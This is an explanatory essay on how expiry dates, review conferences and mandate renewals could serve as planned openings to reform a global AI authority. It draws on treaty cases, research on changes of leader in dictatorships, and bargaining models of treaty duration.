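# Sunset clauses, review conferences and mandate renewals as planned openings to reform a global AI authority

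## What expiry dates, review conferences and mandate renewals are

Some laws, treaties and public bodies have a date on which they end, or on which someone must review them and decide whether they should continue. Examples include arms-control treaties, peacekeeping missions, emergency laws and the charters of some early central banks. Such a date can create a reform opening, a limited period in which changing an institution's rules or leadership is much easier than usual.

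In many governments, openings for reform have come by accident, when a leader died or fell from power. A global AI authority is a hypothetical international body with the power to license, restrict or itself carry out the development of advanced AI. It might never have such an opening, because it would have no single ruler and no rival organisation to lose ground to. The question is whether its founders could schedule openings instead.

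### Four kinds of planned date

A **sunset clause** is a provision that ends a law, treaty or body on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026.

A **review conference** is a scheduled meeting of a treaty's parties to examine how well it is working. The treaty stays in force whatever the meeting decides. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have held one roughly every five years since 1980.

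A **mandate renewal** is a recurring decision by a parent body on whether an agency, mission or panel may continue. The UN Security Council has repeatedly renewed the mandate of its peacekeeping force in Cyprus since 1964, for a few months or a year at a time.

An **interim arrangement** is a founding agreement that is openly temporary and commits its parties to negotiate a lasting one by a set time. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, began under such an agreement in 1964.

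Actual treaties combine these mechanisms. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, had both regular reviews and an initial term of 25 years. Most treaties also let a single party withdraw. Unlike a planned date, withdrawal happens when that party chooses and leaves the rules unchanged for everyone else. The right to withdraw also makes "unlimited duration" a weaker commitment than it sounds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found several with no end date but a right to withdraw over "extraordinary events". One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002. None of the treaties reviewed set out a test for deciding that its purpose had been met and it could end.

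### Where they differ

A treaty's default at expiry is what happens if the date arrives and nobody has agreed on anything. Some treaties with a date in them end, while others continue. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of battle fleets, could first end in 1936 but would have continued past that date if no party had given notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and one notice was enough to end the treaty for every party. New START had the opposite default and would end unless its parties agreed to extend it.

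The default determines what a holdout can do. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, parties may end a treaty either as its own provisions allow or with the consent of all of them. So if a treaty has no exit provisions, a single state that wants to keep it can usually block its termination. If the same treaty has a sunset clause and can be extended only unanimously, any one party can end it by refusing to extend it. Similarly, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto the renewal of a measure that is about to lapse. If the measure is open-ended, that member can veto a resolution to terminate it, which is known as the reverse veto.

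Planned dates also differ in how much the parties can change. The New START extension could change only the treaty's duration, so the limits on warheads and launchers stayed the same. When the Security Council renews a mission's mandate, it can rewrite the mission's tasks. A review conference can adopt shared interpretations of a treaty and plans for carrying it out, but changing the text requires the amendment procedure, which is normally much harder.

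The agenda setter is the party that writes a proposal which the others can only accept or reject. Its advantage depends heavily on the default, meaning what happens if talks fail. Suppose an authority's powers run on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 and now stand at 8. Suppose too that the members whose votes decide the matter want them at 4 and judge any outcome by its distance from 4. If the authority disappears when talks fail, the default is 0, which is four steps away, so these members will accept anything up to 8. An incumbent (whoever holds power under the existing arrangement and gains from its continuation) who drafts the renewal can then keep the powers at 8. If failure instead cuts them back to 3, the same members will accept nothing above 5. A threat of total expiry may therefore produce less reform than a milder one, at least when the incumbent drafts the renewal.

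The table gives the usual pattern for each device. Individual cases depart from it.

| | Default at expiry | Who must agree | What may be changed | Who writes the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunset clause** | The law, treaty or body ends | A legislature, or the treaty's parties, to continue it | Sometimes only the length; anything, if the parties negotiate a successor | The government or parties that want it to continue |
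| **Review conference** | The treaty continues unchanged | Nobody, for the treaty to continue; often all parties, for a joint outcome | Shared readings and action plans; the text only by separate amendment | The conference's president, from the parties' drafts |
| **Mandate renewal** | The body loses its authority to work | The parent body, under its own voting rule | Tasks, size, powers, length of the next term | A member of the parent body, often the same one each time |
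| **Interim arrangement** | Often the temporary terms stay in force until lasting ones replace them | The founding parties, by a majority fixed at the start | In principle everything, including voting shares | A negotiating conference, where large members carry most weight |

If an interim arrangement stays in force by default until the parties agree on lasting terms, any party that prefers the temporary terms has a reason to let the talks drag on.

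### What a global AI authority would do

Proposals for such a body vary widely in ambition. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a fairly modest one, which would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It was modelled on agencies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that goes much further. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so, which might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would allow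 runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with its approval and monitoring. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also track down existing chips, restrict some research into AI algorithms, and interview researchers to check that they were complying. If a state were building superintelligence anyway, the coalition could start with sanctions and escalate to disrupting the work.

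An authority could also build the technology itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out such a project, run by a coalition of democracies. The note defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The higher threshold does constrain American power, as Forethought says, but the United States could still block any major decision because the other members together would hold at most 48% of the votes.

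None of this exists. In September 2026 twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States stayed out (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*). Both the treaty and the joint project depend on American membership, so neither could begin as proposed while that position holds.

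### Why critics fear it could not be undone

The LessWrong essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that controlling how AI chips are used would give whoever ran the controls enormous power, which they could use to make an authoritarian society permanent. It challenges the common comparison between AI chips and uranium. Inspectors can control uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity it generates, but chips are general-purpose, so controlling their use means looking into what a great many people and firms do with them. The essay's author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, spent months looking for a technical method that would pick out only the dangerous uses, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

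Scher and colleagues accept that people could abuse parts of their scheme, but they argue that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and one to ten people might control it. They may well be right about which risk is larger, but the authority could still be hard to remove. Their design also limits how many parties must agree to modify the treaty, so that it can adapt quickly. This makes reform easy if the incumbents, the US and Chinese governments, want it and very hard if they do not.

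An authority that builds AI itself could become even harder to remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast and concentrated enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government, because its board would decide what the world's most capable systems obey. The result could be lock-in, where an institution or its values become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that leaders who are secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty. This is a problem for any scheme of planned expiry or review dates, because the incumbent has the whole term to prepare for its end.

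### Correction against reliance

The case for expiry is that founders make mistakes, and an end date allows an authority that turns out badly to lapse. Forethought argues that the first design of its own project should be temporary, because designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard and people will do it better after more thought. Finke adds that expiry dates are practical, since nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived and states have signed many fixed-term treaties.

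The argument for permanence is that others must be able to rely on the commitment. A government that gives up a lead in AI wants to know that its rivals will not start racing when the limit expires. Finke points out that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare to scale up beforehand, which weakens the limit while it is still in force. Every lobby also knows from the expiry date when to apply pressure. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They would instead end the pause when certain conditions are met, such as the field of AI safety research having a years-long record of success. Someone would then have to certify that the conditions had been met, which a fixed date does not require.

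Thomas Jefferson and James Madison had much the same argument more than two centuries ago. In a letter to Madison of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He thought not, since the earth belongs to the living. To work out how long a generation's authority lasts, he used a French mortality table to calculate that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. In a population of constant size, that is about when the surviving adults stop being a majority. He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

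Jefferson argued that a new generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is no substitute for an expiry date, because no form of government lets the majority always get its way "fairly and without impediment". He wrote that the people cannot assemble themselves, representation is unequal, factions capture the councils and bribery corrupts them. So a bad law can outlive its support, whereas a sunset clause requires those who want to keep the law to win a vote.

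Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, that the same obstacles would make it hard to re-enact good laws, so some that nearly everyone wanted would lapse. Property rights that rest on those laws would lose value as the expiry date approached and would lapse if the laws did. There would also be violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old rules and people who wanted new ones. A constantly revised constitution would lose the respect that comes with age, would breed factions that might not otherwise exist, and might leave the country without a government for a time. He also thought that some debts rightly pass to the next generation, such as the cost of repelling an invasion. Still, he did not reject the principle outright, and said he would be glad to see Congress adopt it as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens, though he had little hope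 of that.

In the table's terms, the two men disagreed about the default. Madison's solution was tacit assent, under which people who do not object to a law may count as accepting it. This works only where objecting is possible and reasonably safe. The kind of authority that the LessWrong essay fears could make objecting impossible or dangerous, and silence would then be little evidence of consent. But Madison's fear of an interregnum still applies to AI. By the figures that Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so even a short gap between one set of limits and the next could give someone time to build one.

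## How changes of leader opened the way to reform

Madison feared the gap between one set of rules and the next, but reformers in dictatorships have often depended on such a gap. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in 1975. Income per head quadrupled under him and demands for political freedom grew, yet Spain stayed a dictatorship. Within a few years of his death, it was among the world's most highly rated democracies. A planned date would have to create a similar opening to reform a global AI authority. Whether that is a high standard depends on how often a leader's death or fall has led to reform, and researchers who have counted the cases seem at first to contradict each other.

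### When assassins hit and when they missed

Leaders often lose power in times of crisis, and the crisis might have brought reform without a change of leader. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, avoided this problem by studying assassination attempts. Once someone has fired at a leader, whether the leader dies is largely luck. A grenade thrown at Idi Amin of Uganda in 1976 bounced off his chest and killed several bystanders. Leaders who survived can therefore serve as a control group for leaders who died.

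Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, and found 298. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. Guns killed their target about 30% of the time and bombs only 7%, so they adjusted for the type of weapon. They also compared countries whose leader was killed with countries whose leader survived on eight characteristics before the attack, including whether they were democratic, whether they were at war and how long the leader had served. Only population differed clearly.

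Autocracies whose leader died in an attack were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the following year than those whose leader survived one. They were 19 points more likely to be democracies ten years after the attack, but much of the difference had disappeared after twenty. Their later changes of leader were more likely to be lawful. Killing a democratic leader had no measurable effect on a country's institutions, presumably because courts, legislatures and elections already limited what one person could do.

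Part of the 13-point difference could come from crackdowns by autocrats who narrowly escaped. Jones and Olken therefore compared both the countries where the leader died and those where he survived with similar countries in years without an attack. Nearly all of the effect came from the deaths, although this comparison is weaker because attacks do not happen at random. Attempts usually fail, so the average attempt changed little. Even a successful one only changed the likelihood of a transition, and most autocracies remained autocracies.

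### Why rich dictatorships changed more

*Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) found that countries do become more democratic as they grow richer, but mostly after the ruler has gone. It listed the 21 dictators under whom average income rose above $6,000 a year in 1990 prices. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the dictator left. The measure is Polity2, a 21-point scale of how open the competition for power is and how far the executive is constrained. The average gain was 8.1 points, against 1.1 for non-democracies in general. Spain gained 17 points after Franco, while Syria gained only 2 after Hafez al-Assad.

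When a popular movement both removes a dictator and rewrites the constitution, the dictator's exit may not have caused the reform. Treisman therefore looked separately at 100 rulers who died of natural causes, since politics has little influence on the timing of such deaths. In the ten years after these deaths, countries with an income of $10,000 per head moved almost 4 points further towards democracy than those with $1,000. In decades when no leader left, income made no difference. Peaceful, regular exits had a stronger effect than violent ones.

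Pressure for reform can build for years under a dictator without changing anything, then take effect once he leaves. In poor countries, where there was less pressure, one dictator usually replaced another. If institutions behave the same way, a scheduled review will achieve little unless many members already want change.

### When dictators died in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) came to a much gloomier conclusion in *When Dictators Die*: most changes of leader create chances for regime change, but deaths in office do not. They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and published the main figures in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* on the political science site Good Authority.

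| | Natural death in office | Other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Regime intact after one year** | 87% | 43% |
| **Regime intact after five years** | 76% | 32% |
| **Coup in the year of exit** | 6% | 32% |
| **Share of collapsed regimes that became democracies** | 30% | 46% |

Multiplying these figures together suggests that about 4% of natural deaths led to democracy within a year, compared with about 26% of other exits.

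Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the officials who remain when a dictator dies. These officials chose to support him to the end, and they will keep their privileges only if the system survives. They could lose everything by fighting among themselves, so they agree on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave interim power to the chairman of the Senate. The elite installed the prime minister instead, and two months later the political system was unchanged.

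Rulers who died in office had also served for 16 years on average, compared with 7 for those who left in other ways. A long reign seems to make democracy harder to build. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) reports that between 1992 and 2019, democracy followed 24% of the exits of autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years, and 48% of the exits of those with shorter reigns. For long-serving rulers aged 65 or over who had concentrated power in their own hands, the figure was 8%. Such rulers tend to weaken institutions and sideline competent officials, which leaves their opponents little on which to build a democracy. Repression still usually eased in the five years after they left, even where the regime survived.

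### Why the findings differ

These studies compare different things. In a coup or revolt, somebody is already strong enough to remove the ruler, so it is unsurprising that more regimes collapse then than after a natural death. But that comparison doesn't show whether a death creates a better chance of reform than another year under the same ruler. Jones and Olken's control group, in which the ruler survived, comes closer to showing this. They also found that natural and accidental deaths made institutional change more likely, but by much less than assassinations did and only in the most extreme autocracies.

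One possible reason is advance warning. Rumours that Karimov was gravely ill had circulated for weeks before he died, whereas an assassination usually takes everyone by surprise. None of these studies tests that explanation, and countries where people try to assassinate the leader may differ from others in ways that also favour reform. If warning matters, though, planned dates are at a disadvantage because they give years of notice.

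The researchers also measure different outcomes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a regime as surviving if the same group holds power under the same rules. By that definition, the Soviet regime survived Leonid Brezhnev's death in office in 1982, because the Communist Party still ruled five years later. On Treisman's measure, the country gained 7 points in the decade after Brezhnev, as Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms. Treisman's approach is probably more useful for an AI authority. Its members might want to change its powers or voting shares without abolishing it, and a study that measures only collapse would miss such reforms.

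The cases also differ in whether anyone had settled the succession. According to Good Authority, 22% of regimes collapsed after a ruler's death where power was highly personal, compared with 6% where a strong party, an army or some other institution could organise the handover. In a recent example of a quick handover, Mojtaba Khamenei became Iran's supreme leader about a week after American and Israeli strikes killed his father, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, observed in March that the system had not fractured and that the Revolutionary Guards had gained power. In July, Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported that the new leader's whereabouts were still unknown. This is a single wartime case, and reform sometimes takes a decade to follow a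 change of leader.

Arranging a succession can also backfire. Many observers think that Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son helped turn the elite against him before the revolution of 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan resigned in 2019 in favour of a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but continued to chair the country's Security Council. In January 2022 Tokayev used a wave of protests to force him out of that post. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that most autocrats avoid naming an heir because the heir could gather a following and push them out early.

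### How a sudden exit creates an opening

When a dictator has named no heir and nobody knows when he will die, officials who prepare for his death risk looking like traitors, so few do. When he dies, they lose the person who could promote or imprison them, and their loyalty does not pass automatically to anyone else. Several rivals may claim it, and since none can be sure of winning, each has a reason to look for allies and offer them something in return. Officials who relied on the old ruler's promises of jobs, money or protection now need new guarantees, and may get them in the form of new rules. Treisman suggests that such a struggle can lead to reform if deadlocked factions agree to share power or if a new leader seeks support from the wider public.

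This explanation is plausible, but Treisman had no data to test the part about elite rivalry. He did have data on protests, and those that followed a leader's exit did not explain the later reforms. The evidence better supported a simpler explanation, which is selection. Reform-minded autocrats tend to lose power early, either in the freer elections they allow or in coups, so those who last are mostly those who resist change. After adjusting for country and period, the share of leaders in non-democracies with a university degree fell from 58% in their first year in office to 36% in their thirtieth. A new leader is therefore more likely to be a reformer than the long-serving leader he replaces.

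A reform opening can make things worse. Autocrats in their early years in power are more likely than long-serving ones to liberalise, but they are also more likely to increase repression, make major changes to the constitution and start military disputes.

### What a known date can copy

Surprise is the one feature of a sudden change of leader that a planned date cannot reproduce, because the incumbent has the whole term to prepare. But opponents have the same notice and may be able to use it. Planning for a dictator's succession can be fatal, whereas a government that belongs to a treaty can openly prepare amendments for the next conference. How much the notice helps reformers therefore depends on how safe it is to oppose the authority.

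Personal loyalties would mostly survive the expiry date of a mandate. If the members renew the mandate and the same director, board and staff remain, nobody has to decide whom to obey. The selection process that Treisman found also cannot operate, because there is no new leader. A sunset clause would reproduce that part of a succession only if it also ended the terms of the people in charge, as presidential term limits are meant to do.

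A renewal date can create the kind of uncertainty that rivals face after a leader's death only if the result of the vote is in doubt. When everyone expects another routine extension, no one needs to bargain for votes. An authority whose mandate ends in 2040 cannot firmly promise a member anything for 2041, so members who want the arrangement to continue may have to offer concessions to those who are less keen. In this respect a planned date probably comes closest to the effect of a death, but only if members believe that the authority might really lapse.

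### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Political scientists often call such openings policy windows, a term that John Kingdon's 1984 book made standard. Kingdon thought that many of these windows open on a schedule, such as when legislation comes up for renewal. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett 1998) draws four types from his work. Routine windows follow from fixed procedures such as elections and budgets, and discretionary windows open when a politician decides to take up an issue. Spillover windows open when a related subject is already under discussion, and random windows open after an accident or crisis. An expiry date would open a routine window. A leader's unexpected death clearly belongs with the unpredictable windows, though it does not fit neatly into any of the four types.

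Howlett tested the idea on Canada. He counted how often six issues, among them acid rain, capital punishment and the constitution, came up in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992. Mentions of all six were linked to the speech from the throne, in which the government sets out its plans for a session. Total mentions also rose shortly before and after elections. But most of the links were weak. The correlations with throne speeches ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match.

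Howlett found no random windows, but his method could have missed them, so the finding is not a strong reason for reformers to rely on the calendar. He tested whether mentions of an issue looked like pure noise. An issue that followed a regular cycle and was also hit by one rare shock would not look like pure noise, so the shock could go unnoticed. Howlett urges caution because he had only six cases. He also counted mentions in parliament, and politicians can discuss a subject every year without changing anything. His results suggest that a date can get an authority's rules onto the agenda, but they give no reason to think that the members would then agree to change them.

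### If those in charge do not die

Human institutions have had both kinds of window because every leader eventually dies. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that advanced AI could remove this source of change. AI systems do not age, and an institution could store copies in many places so that no accident or assassin could destroy them all. It could also use error-correcting codes to keep their goals intact. If a system's values seemed to be drifting, the institution could restart an earlier version and ask it to judge whether they had. Medical progress might also stop human rulers from ageing.

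Finnveden and colleagues cite two very different views of how much difference this would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. Both views can be right if a few very long reigns matter far more than the average one.

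Coups and revolts would still threaten a ruler who never aged. Soldiers and police can bring down a government by changing sides or standing aside, but if loyal AI systems did their work, there would be nobody to defect. Even the death of a human ruler might then create no opening for reform, because the systems that enforce the rules could carry on as before.

The argument makes the strong assumptions that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, that its designers can give it the goals they intend, and that the institution starts with unchallenged military and economic power and wants to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such stability is feasible, but make no claim about how likely it is. They are confident that an institution could preserve information and fend off rivals, but less sure that it could prevent every kind of drift in its AI systems'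 values. A global AI authority might not meet these conditions. If governments appointed its board and people did most of its work, elections, retirements and deaths would still change who ran it.

*AGI and Lock-in* allows that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders had approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A scheduled vote on renewal could be one of these sources, if the AI systems defending the institution would accept a vote to end it.

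## Models and statistics on when treaties should end

Founders who want a scheduled vote on an authority's future have to decide when to hold it and what should happen if the vote fails. Economists and political scientists have modelled both choices, usually for trade, arms control or climate treaties, and have tested parts of the models on samples of real treaties. The models give fairly clear advice. The statistics support only some of it, because researchers know which end dates governments chose but can rarely tell what would have happened without them.

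### Why governments agree to an end date

A government often signs a treaty without knowing how much it will gain. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) models two states that expect to benefit from cooperating but learn how the benefits will divide between them only after the treaty has been in force for a while.

The simplest version has two periods. The states first bargain over the split they expect, and the result reflects their relative power. They then choose between one treaty that covers both periods and two shorter treaties with a renegotiation in between. Renegotiating takes resources, but it lets them correct the split using what they learned in the first period. According to notes on the paper from the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011), the model also assumes that both states care about the future, dislike risk and start with the same beliefs. It further assumes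 that they can break the treaty but face a penalty for doing so, and that a text providing for every contingency would be too difficult to write.

The states' dislike of risk is essential, as a made-up example shows. Suppose cooperation will yield 100 in the second period and the two states want to share it equally. Without a renegotiation, one will get 80 and the other 20, and neither knows in advance which it will be. If each state values a gain by its square root (a common way to represent dislike of risk), an even chance of 80 or 20 is worth the same to it as a certain 45. Each would therefore give up as much as 5 to be sure of its 50. If the split were instead 60 to 40, that certainty would be worth only about 0.5, and the states would probably sign for both periods to avoid a second negotiation.

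Renegotiation is also less useful when there is more noise, Koremenos's term for changes in outcomes that have nothing to do with the treaty. If a treaty lowers a member's yearly results by 4 units and unrelated events typically move them by 10 in either direction, the member can learn almost nothing about the treaty's effect from one year. Even an average over 25 years would typically be off by 2. This problem could be extreme for an AI authority. After ten years without a catastrophe, its members would not know whether the authority had prevented one or none had been coming.

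The uncertainty in the 2001 model eventually goes away. When Koremenos extends the model to an unlimited future, the states choose between a permanent treaty and a single trial treaty followed by a permanent one. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its parties made permanent at the end of its first 25 years. This logic supports a trial period for a new authority but gives no reason to repeat the trial every ten years.

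Repeated expiry makes more sense if new uncertainty keeps arising. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, considered unpredictable events that occur after states sign and are beyond their control. She predicted that states would use fixed terms more when they faced greater uncertainty or disliked risk more, and less when such terms were burdensome. Advances in AI would presumably keep creating this kind of uncertainty.

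### How long a term should last

Choosing the length of a term involves a trade-off between negotiating often and living with outdated rules. Milton Harris and Bengt Holmström analysed this trade-off for contracts in 1987, and Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, applies it to climate treaties. A much simpler calculation can illustrate it.

Let each renegotiation cost k. Let the loss from outdated terms start at zero after each renegotiation and grow by d every year. Over a term of T years, the negotiating cost averages k/T a year and the loss averages dT/2 a year, so the total yearly cost is

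k/T + dT/2

The yearly cost is lowest when T = √(2k/d), where its two parts are equal. With k = 50 and d = 4, the best term is 5 years and the yearly cost is 20. If rules go out of date 25 times as fast, so that d = 100, the best term is 1 year. The term shrinks by a factor of only 5 because the parties incur k again every time they meet.

In the slower case, choosing a term of 10 years or 2½ years instead of 5 would raise the yearly cost only from 20 to 25. But if the founders chose 5 years and the faster case turned out to apply, the yearly cost would be 260, compared with 100 for annual talks. This is a reason to let members bring the date forward if AI moves faster than they expected.

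Very short terms may be a mistake even for a fast-moving technology, because k includes not only diplomats' time but also the chance that the talks fail and the damage that would follow. For a body that holds back a dangerous technology, this risk could be by far the largest part of k. If it raised k to 5,000, the best term in the faster case would be ten years.

Governments often choose the length of real treaty terms for more mundane reasons. The Kyoto Protocol's first set of emission limits ran for five years. The second ran for eight, because governments wanted it to last until their pledges under the Paris Agreement took effect.

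### Bargaining against the default

The length of the term matters less if the authority can turn the renewal to its own advantage. As the earlier example showed, when an incumbent drafts the renewal, fear of total expiry can help it keep its powers. The same fear can leave an authority stronger than it would have been with no expiry date. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out this reasoning in 1978 for votes on public spending.

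Suppose an authority's powers can range from 0 to 100 and now stand at 60. The members whose consent it needs would prefer 40. The authority wants 90, and it sets the agenda.

| If the members refuse | Default level of powers | Most the members will accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No expiry date, so nothing changes** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **The authority ends** | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| **The authority falls back to a reduced mandate** | 30 | 50 | 50 |

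With no expiry date, the authority's powers stay at 60, because the members reject any increase and the authority never proposes a cut. Under a sunset clause, refusing to renew would end the authority and leave the members 40 steps below the level they want. They will therefore accept any level up to 40 steps above it, so the authority asks for 80. The clause, which the founders meant as a check, gives the authority a third more power than it would have had with no expiry date.

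The reduced mandate works better because it would leave the members at 30, only 10 steps below their preferred level of 40, so they accept nothing above 50. For any default below their preferred level, the most they will accept is as far above that level as the default is below it. In this example, the renewal cuts the authority's powers only if the default is above 20.

These results depend heavily on who writes the proposal. If the members could draft and adopt a text without the authority's consent, they would choose 40 whatever the default. In practice, members can often amend a draft, though they may need the authority's technical staff to tell them what an amendment would do. An authority might also make its expiry more frightening than it needs to be, for instance by neglecting to plan who would watch the data centres if its mandate lapsed.

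### How common fixed terms are

Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their treaties. The data set, called COIL after her Continent of International Law project, covers economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements from 1925 to 2004. One group of coders judged what problems each agreement had to deal with, and a separate group recorded its provisions.

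Most of the agreements have a fixed term. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the share is over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Koremenos (2019) reports in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that coders found high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation in 60% of the whole sample. Agreements with high uncertainty were more likely to have fixed terms.

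Cooperation can continue after an agreement expires. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States signed four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods. All four covered cotton, but some of the later ones left out tobacco and tallow. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko measured the reliability of American commitments by how long they stayed on the official list of agreements in force. Koremenos objected that this method treats an agreement that ended on schedule as a failure.

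She also argues that permanence can be a sign of a weak commitment, because governments readily agree to permanent treaties that require little of them. Her example is the permanent convention against racial discrimination, which she says arguably required less change from governments than a series of temporary agreements on coffee. The comparison is suggestive, but the two subjects are too different for it to show what effect the end dates had. However, *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents a model in which the possibility that a country will leave makes it best to cooperate less from the start.

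A more basic limitation is that COIL contains only agreements that entered into force. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, summarises her claim that under high uncertainty an agreement can exist only if it has a fixed term. Testing that claim would require a sample of failed negotiations, to see how many broke down because one side insisted on permanence. Koremenos devotes an appendix to the problem, but analysing successful negotiations cannot supply the missing cases.

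The typical agreement in the sample also creates no intergovernmental body. COIL is therefore mainly evidence about how states make contracts with one another, and provides much less evidence about how to design an organisation with its own staff, budget and interest in survival.

Governments may also reuse terms that worked for them before. In *Design in Context*, Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) reanalysed Koremenos's data and added earlier agreements between the same partners, which her tests had left out. They found that these earlier agreements influence the terms of new ones. Some fixed terms in the sample may therefore reflect the partners' working relationship more than a careful estimate of uncertainty. The founders of a first global AI authority would have little such history to draw on.

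### How coffee exporters redivided their shares

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is probably the best example of an end date that moved power away from incumbents. It gave each exporting country a quota to hold up the world price, and it relied on importing countries to police the quotas. A country's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change.

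Koremenos thinks the dispute would have been impossible to settle for good. The exporters instead settled it for a few years and agreed to negotiate again. They redivided the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8%. The United States joined because it feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American allies during the Cold War, but it would quite likely have refused an agreement with no end date.

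Brazil thus gave up about a fifth of its share without a coup, a war or a change of regime, presumably because the price of all its coffee would have dropped without an agreement. In 1989 the members could not agree on new quotas, the system collapsed, and prices fell sharply. Koremenos counts the end of the cartel as a success, on the grounds that it had solved the problems for which governments created it, though farmers who had depended on the higher price may have disagreed.

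The case is encouraging for anyone worried about voting shares that founders fix at the start, such as the 52% that Forethought's proposal would give the United States in a joint AI project. But Brazil could not earn much from coffee without the other exporters, and it could not force them to cooperate. A state that controlled the world's most capable AI systems might need the other members much less when the date arrived.

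### Faster talks, but more of them

Coffee exporters could compromise on their shares partly because the shares would not bind them for long. When an agreement will last for decades, a slightly better share is worth much more, so each side has more reason to hold out for it. Game theorists had emphasised that states cooperate more readily if they expect to deal with one another for a long time, since they have more to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the same long future can also delay agreement.

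Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the idea on a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no fixed term and the parties did not otherwise expect it to be short.

Speed could be valuable for AI, where a treaty that took an extra two years might come too late. But a fixed term commits the parties to further talks. If a temporary deal takes one year to negotiate and a permanent one takes two, the first renewal uses up the time saved, unless renewals go faster than the original talks.

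The result also does not prove that giving a treaty an end date speeds up negotiations. Governments may choose permanent treaties for their most contentious subjects, on which talks would have been slow anyway. The sample also leaves out negotiations that never produced an agreement. If demands for permanence caused some of those failures, permanence hinders agreement more than the study suggests.

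### When states reopen their treaties

Setting a date on which states may renegotiate a treaty does not guarantee that they will. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) examines what happened to 2,043 bilateral investment treaties. These protect companies that invest abroad, and many let a company take the host government to international arbitration. Most have an initial term of ten years, after which either government can withdraw or ask for changes.

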